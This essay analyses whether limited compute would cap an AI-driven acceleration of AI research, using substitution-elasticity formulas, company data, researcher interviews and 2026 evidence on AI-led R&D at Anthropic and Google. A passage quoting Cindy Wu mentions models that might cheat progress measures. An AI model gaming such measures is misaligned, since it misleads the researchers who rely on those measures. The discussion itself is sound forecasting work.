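research speed = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

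C is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labour, both measured as multiples of today's level. The weight a reflects how much compute matters today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and with compute fixed at today's level there is a ceiling:

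greatest possible speed-up = (1 ÷ a)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to AI research with equal weights (a = ½). A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods at an accelerating pace without more hardware. The ceilings below come from that paper, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

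| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No ceiling |

The elasticity makes only a modest difference when labour grows tenfold, but it matters far more when labour grows a thousandfold, as it might if companies could copy an AI researcher at will.

The speed-up also depends on a, the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If a is two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling drops from 32 to less than 8 at an elasticity of 0.83, and from 2 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5. An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling, but with a at two-thirds, ten times the labour would still only about double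 the speed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding compute fixed in this case cuts the returns to research effort to a third. That would put all their estimates of those returns below the level at which progress could keep accelerating without more hardware.

No one has a reliable value for the elasticity. One estimate for labour and capital equipment in American manufacturing is 0.7. Tadepalli uses 0.61 as a baseline for substitution between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In the formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.61 would give a ceiling of about 3.

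Forethought gives several reasons why figures from factories may be too low for AI research. The figures come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that make better use of whatever is plentiful. Factories may take decades to reorganise, but AI researchers that think very fast might reorganise their work in weeks.

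These are good reasons to distrust the factory estimates, but they don't provide a better estimate. Forethought favours elasticities between 0.83 and 1, mainly because a maximum speed-up below 10 times seems implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. That judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as stopping bad experiments early and running smaller ones. But Forethought is then choosing the elasticity by guessing the speed-up, which the formula was supposed to predict.

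### An estimate from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies:

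ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute and the company responds with 2 per cent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that figure is right, labour substitutes easily for compute, and limited compute would not cap how much fast AI researchers could speed up research.

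They then tried a version in which near-frontier experiments, rather than compute, are the scarce input. These are experiments large enough to be informative about the biggest models. The number a company can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs, so the same research compute allows fewer of them as models grow. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

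The results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a smaller share on wages. Measured by the FLOP, compute was quickly getting cheaper, so companies appear to have switched to the cheaper input, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by the experiment, companies appear to have spent more on an input even as it became more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

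The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which pulls the estimated elasticity towards zero. If staff numbers had varied independently of prices and of training compute, the equation would have given an elasticity of exactly zero, however well labour could replace experiments.

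The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. Companies may have bought more compute because scaling worked, not because the price fell. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate dropped to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 makes the inputs weak complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights, the ceiling would still be over 300.

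In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could randomly vary the labour and compute its teams get and compare the results. Using AI labour in the trial would be cheaper than using people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

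### The slow-corporations argument

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies that each have 10 million chip-years of compute but spread it over very different lengths of time. Comparing them is a way to think about the question without price data.

| Company | Researchers and engineers | Working time | H100 chips | Chips per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | 500 million | 625,000 |
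| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | 10 million | 2,500 |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | 200,000 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that SlowCorp's loss is at least tenfold, and they use this as a guide to AutomatedCorp's gain, which they put at about 20-fold. To allow for the inefficiency of large groups, they give AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff and SlowCorp a fifth of it. Under their assumptions, each of these differences in staff changes useful labour roughly threefold.

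The substitution formula shows when this symmetry holds. Leaving ability aside, 50 times the working time and three times the useful staff make about 150 times the labour at each step. With equal weights at NormalCorp, an original calculation gives:

| Elasticity | SlowCorp's progress, as a share of NormalCorp's | AutomatedCorp's progress, as a multiple of NormalCorp's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/76 | 2 |
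| 0.83 | 1/22 | 7 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 12 |

SlowCorp's loss and AutomatedCorp's gain match only when the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute is 1. Below that, the worse SlowCorp does, the less AutomatedCorp gains. Someone who expects SlowCorp to achieve almost nothing may therefore believe that thinking and compute are strong complements, in which case they can also expect little from AutomatedCorp without contradicting themselves.

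Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection with their comparison to wheat, land and water. They reply that nothing suggests the present balance is special. Their example is aliens who have as much compute as we do, but think 50 times more slowly and have no outstanding researchers. These aliens could also argue that faster thinking would not help much, and they would be wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that the benefits of faster thinking end just above human speed. But the aliens would have far more chips than they could use, while one of the AI researchers Forethought interviewed described a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. That is some evidence that people are closer than the aliens to the point where faster thinking stops helping.

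A commenter on the post raised a different problem, that current research methods suit the current ratio of labour to compute. SlowCorp could not complete an ordinary pretraining run, which takes longer than a week, and its staff would struggle to find uses for 625,000 chips each. If researchers had always worked under such conditions, they would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the routine testing. SlowCorp would then do much better than it would today.

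Part of SlowCorp's imagined failure therefore comes from unsuitable methods, and AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore the difficulty of spreading a training run over more chips, but this answers only the part of the objection about the unfinished run. The commenter could not guess how well SlowCorp would do if it adapted its methods, and without such a guess the comparison is much less persuasive.

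### Whether near-frontier experiments are the scarce input

Greenblatt and Lifland's best historical evidence is that compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet while both compute and labour have remained useful. Davidson objected that compute may be the wrong thing to count. If research depends on near-frontier experiments, the number researchers can run has grown far less than total compute, because training runs grew too. In that case, the period since AlexNet doesn't show what happens when the scarce input to research grows ten-million-fold.

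This view requires that small experiments reveal little about large models. Davidson tried to make that plausible by asking whether anyone could have developed RLHF on models the size of GPT-2. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports related evidence from a University of Chicago team that the improvements that help most at scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and validate.

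One reply is that a company that can run few large experiments could aim for a smaller final model. AutomatedCorp might plan a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thousandth of the training compute it could otherwise use, and do many experiments close to that size. Greenblatt and Lifland's side of the discussion estimated that this reduction would cancel out a little over four years of progress in methods. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, it would be closer to six and a half years. If research went 20 times as fast at the smaller scale, AutomatedCorp would make up the six and a half years in about four months, provided enough good ideas remained to be found there.

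Forethought also replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in methods should have slowed, and it apparently hasn't. But the number of researchers rose over the same period, which may have hidden some of the effect. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured progress in methods to the transformer becoming more useful as compute grew. This also weakens the argument, because progress of that kind could continue for years while researchers discovered fewer new methods.

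Forethought also points out that when a better method halves the compute needed to reach a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models with that ability. This helps if researchers can learn from models of fixed ability, but not if they need experiments close in size to the largest run, since the largest runs grow to use whatever compute is available. In principle, thinking can replace even the chips, and Forethought gives the toy example of an unlimited number of AI researchers doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads.

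### Five researchers' guesses

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers described a hypothetical company that replaces each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the copies run on additional chips. The interviewees then estimated how long this company would take to make various amounts of progress, measured by the ordinary pace.

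| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises the range as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. In the formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour gives a twofold speed-up at an elasticity of 0.5 and a twentyfold one at about 0.93. The interviews are therefore consistent with nearly as wide a range of elasticities as the economists' estimates.

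Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. Under the arrival-time model, their guesses about the speed-up imply how much of a project experiments take up. If the extra copies add nothing and hardware dates never matter, thinking 30 times as fast gives a 1.5-fold speed-up when experiments take up about two-thirds of a project, and a 20-fold speed-up when they take up only about 2 per cent.

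The researchers also disagreed about how much time smaller-scale experiments would save, and the near-frontier argument depends on this. Researcher 1 thought they would make the experimental part of a project 5 per cent faster, while researcher 3 thought they would make it ten times as fast. These two also gave the lowest and highest estimates of overall progress. Researcher 4's estimated speed-up falls from 10 to about 3 over the longer period, as it would if the copies quickly used up a backlog of easy improvements. Researchers 1 and 5 instead expected larger speed-ups over longer periods.

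Five people are too few to represent the field, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. Forethought considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The five were also guessing about a situation nobody had experienced. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports separate simulations that hold compute constant and reach a similar range. It concludes that AI progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been recently and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change of approach.

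### How research has changed since 2012

Several of the old delays came from a shortage of people and money. AlexNet's delay, for example, shows how much the field would have gained from paying more attention to neural networks in 2009, but they now get plenty of attention. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Overdue ideas probably still exist, especially outside the approaches that most of these people work on, but there is no reason to expect as many per researcher as in 2009.

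AI companies could add thinking by running more copies of an AI researcher or by running each copy faster, and forecasts often combine the two in one number. The 900-fold increase in Forethought's interviews is 30 times 30, but the two factors aren't interchangeable. A commenter on the slow-corporations post suggested that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt and Lifland's side replied that even with a harsh penalty for working in parallel, 50 times the workers would be worth about 5 times the speed, and that AutomatedCorp's researchers also think 50 times as fast. That answers the objection for AutomatedCorp, but it also means that a company with the extra copies and not the extra speed would gain far less.

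Ho and Whitfill add that common economic models put no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so enough researchers could make unlimited progress almost at once. They object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, couldn't do that in five minutes. Adding copies doesn't add ability either, so an unlimited supply of GPT-2s would be of little use.

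Researchers also have far more computing power per person now than in 2012. AlexNet's creators had two gaming cards. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100s per person, with a combined peak speed about 800,000 times that of the two cards together, though on less precise arithmetic. If small experiments are informative, faster thinking could therefore be worth more now than the old delays suggest.

The comparison reverses if only near-frontier experiments count. AlexNet's final run took five and a half days, so its three creators could have repeated it about 66 times a year on the same two cards. Josh You, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI's other research and development compute in 2024 was enough to repeat its final runs only about nine more times. The company also had to share that compute among a much larger staff. If its researchers had thought faster, they would soon have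 been limited by how few large experiments they could run.

Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and checking how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones. A full test would need a frontier-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

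## What laboratories found when AI took over much of the research work

AI systems now do much of the research work at the leading AI companies, which provides a test, though a rougher one than a controlled trial. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. If a shortage of thinking had been holding the field back, this much extra labour should have made progress noticeably faster.

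### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

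The measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

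METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

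Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks, the evidence most relevant to whether computing power or ideas are the limit. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot examine METR's reasons.

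In a document published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

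Progress can also speed up for reasons other than more research labour. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a single family of methods. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The faster pace looks sustained only when unreleased models are included, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

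Google reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, since Google may use AI less heavily in research or require a larger effect before calling it significant. Automating some parts of a project also saves little time if the remaining parts take the longest.

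If METR is right about Anthropic, extra thinking made advances happen sooner while training compute grew no faster than before. At least some of those advances were therefore idea-limited by the definition used for the historical cases. The extent to which computing power still held them back depends on how much extra thinking it took to double the pace.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

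*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI has increased their own output about 12-fold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a gain of roughly this size.

The argument starts from the fact that models improve through more training compute as well as better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then:

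overall pace = w + (1 − w) × speed of research on methods

Here w is the share of past progress that came from growth in training compute. If w is between a third and a half, doubling the overall pace requires research on methods to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That research needs both experiments and labour. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in research speed. After allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra puts the required gain in labour at 4 to 9 times.

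Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. At the old pace, new hires and additional compute made up for this. A faster pace uses up ideas faster, so the gain from AI has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, meaning that researchers do everything ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many of them. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

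The close match with the staff's figure of 12 is weak evidence for an elasticity of 1, because other elasticities also fit METR's range. The next table, an original calculation, applies the substitution formula with equal weights to a 12-fold and a 120-fold gain in labour. It does not account for ideas becoming harder to find. Each range covers values of w from a half to a third.

| Elasticity | Overall pace with 12 times the labour | Overall pace with 120 times the labour |
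|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 3.6 to 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 to 2.6 | 6.0 to 7.6 |

All the values in the middle column lie between 1.3 and 3, the range that would not surprise METR. The present data are therefore consistent with both a field in which labour has nearly reached its ceiling and one with no ceiling.

METR's estimates count against the idea that labour is all that matters. If research on methods needed no computing power, 12 times the labour would have raised the overall pace to between 6.5 and 8.3 times its old level, far above METR's range. A compute limit would produce a large gap between labour gains and overall progress.

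The gap could also have other explanations. The staff's 12-fold figure is an informal guess, and people may judge the gain by the tasks where AI helps them most. If the true gain were 3-fold, most of the gap would disappear. AI may also have done work that people would otherwise have skipped as not worth their time.

By late 2026, Anthropic was spending far more on compute and had more staff. METR's finding about compute concerns training, but if compute for experiments grew faster than before, that growth may have caused part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

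AI labour runs on chips, so a company can no longer do more thinking without using more computing power. OpenAI's heaviest users get through $7,000 of coding agents in a day, which would rent about 190 H100 chips for 24 hours at $1.50 an hour each. A laboratory now has to choose between using a chip to run an experiment and using it to work out which experiment to run. In the historical cases, those two uses hardly competed.

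The measured doubling still surprised some informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the two researchers who made the slow-corporations argument, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### The argument from mathematics

Patel now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how suddenly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved open problems, including a Millennium Prize Problem, which took 88 hours.

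Patel argues that AI research suits current AI systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions. AI companies care much less about concepts. They want methods that train better models, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Much of the progress towards such methods comes from persistence and from combining ideas in neighbouring areas, and current systems are very good at both.

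Patel's example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already seen that attention helps with parallel training and long texts. That would have been mid-2015, and residual connections did not appear until that December, so an inventor would have had to think of them too or do without. The claim is plausible, and more modest than the upper estimate of five years. It also concerns a single advance that is already known to have worked.

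A mathematician or a computer program can check a proof by reading it, and a failed attempt uses up only thinking time, but testing a training method requires training a model. Suppose a system takes 88 hours to devise a method and then needs a 30-day run to test it. Thinking ten times as fast would shorten the project from 808 hours to 729, making it only about 1.1 times as fast.

Faster thinking speeds up a project much more when the experiments are small. Eight H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation could repeat the computation for all the transformer paper's experiments in about three and a half hours. If that much computation were enough to test the new method, thinking ten times as fast would make the project more than seven times as fast. The strength of the analogy with mathematics therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models.

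Critics have also questioned whether AI research has clear enough goals. Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a measure of progress before a system can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that pretraining already has an exact measure, the model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Improvements on narrow measures also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both proved useful well beyond those uses.

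The history supports each side on different advances. The transformer fits Patel's description well, because translation had a standard score and the new design raised it. GPT-style scaling fits less well, because researchers could not tell from prediction error what a larger model would be able to do. RLHF had no ready-made score, and much of OpenAI's progress came from deciding what to ask people to judge. Even a clear score is not always enough. In InnovationEval, two models had one and still failed to rediscover a recent training method.

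Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the training texts and network designs of 2019 to 2026 and found that better data improved pretraining more than better designs did. The public text collections improved mainly because researchers learned to filter text and generate artificial text. This work requires no expertise outside machine learning, so AI systems that are good at machine learning might be able to make further gains in the same way.

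This suggests that there is room for progress without another invention like the transformer. Researchers still need experiments, because they have to train models on a new collection of data to find out whether it is better. Patel estimated that the study cost between tens of thousands of dollars and about $100,000. At current prices, $100,000 rents nearly a third of the compute used to train GPT-3, so people outside the large companies can now afford comparisons of this kind. It is still uncertain whether the results hold for the largest models.

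### Data that would separate the two views

A further large rise in AI labour would provide the clearest evidence. As the table shows, going from 12 to 120 times the labour would barely change the overall pace at an elasticity of 0.5, but would roughly triple it at an elasticity of 1. If AI systems take over most of the remaining research work in the next year or two and the pace stays near twice the old pace, the case for a compute limit will be much stronger. If it rises to five or six times the old pace while compute grows as before, a tight compute limit will be hard to defend.

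The index may not show such a rise. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its models already get most of the questions right. A much better model can then gain only a few points, and the flattening would look just like a compute limit. A fair test needs harder tasks, preferably ones researchers choose before they see the results.

Comparing companies could also help. If experiments are the scarce input, AI labour should speed up research most at companies with plenty of experiment compute per researcher. If ideas are scarce instead, the gain should depend mainly on how capable the AI systems are and how much the company uses them. Google and Anthropic have now published opposite findings, but outsiders can't tell which explanation fits without comparable figures for experiment compute and AI use.

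Two METR researchers who worked on the economic paper by Cunningham and colleagues wrote in July (METR, 2026) that the least certain part of their model was how much progress in methods speeds up as AI systems become more capable. They listed data, experiments and computing power among the things that could end an acceleration, but did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid one. Companies already hold much of the data needed to reduce this uncertainty. Anthropic's redacted estimates of progress in methods would address it directly, especially alongside figures for the compute its researchers used in experiments.

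Companies could also measure how well the methods that AI systems discover work at larger scale, by recording the size of the experiment in which a system first found each improvement and, later, the gain in the final model. If most improvements from small experiments survived, faster thinking could produce a lot of progress on the chips companies already have. Otherwise, AI systems doing research would have to wait for large training runs, as human researchers do now.
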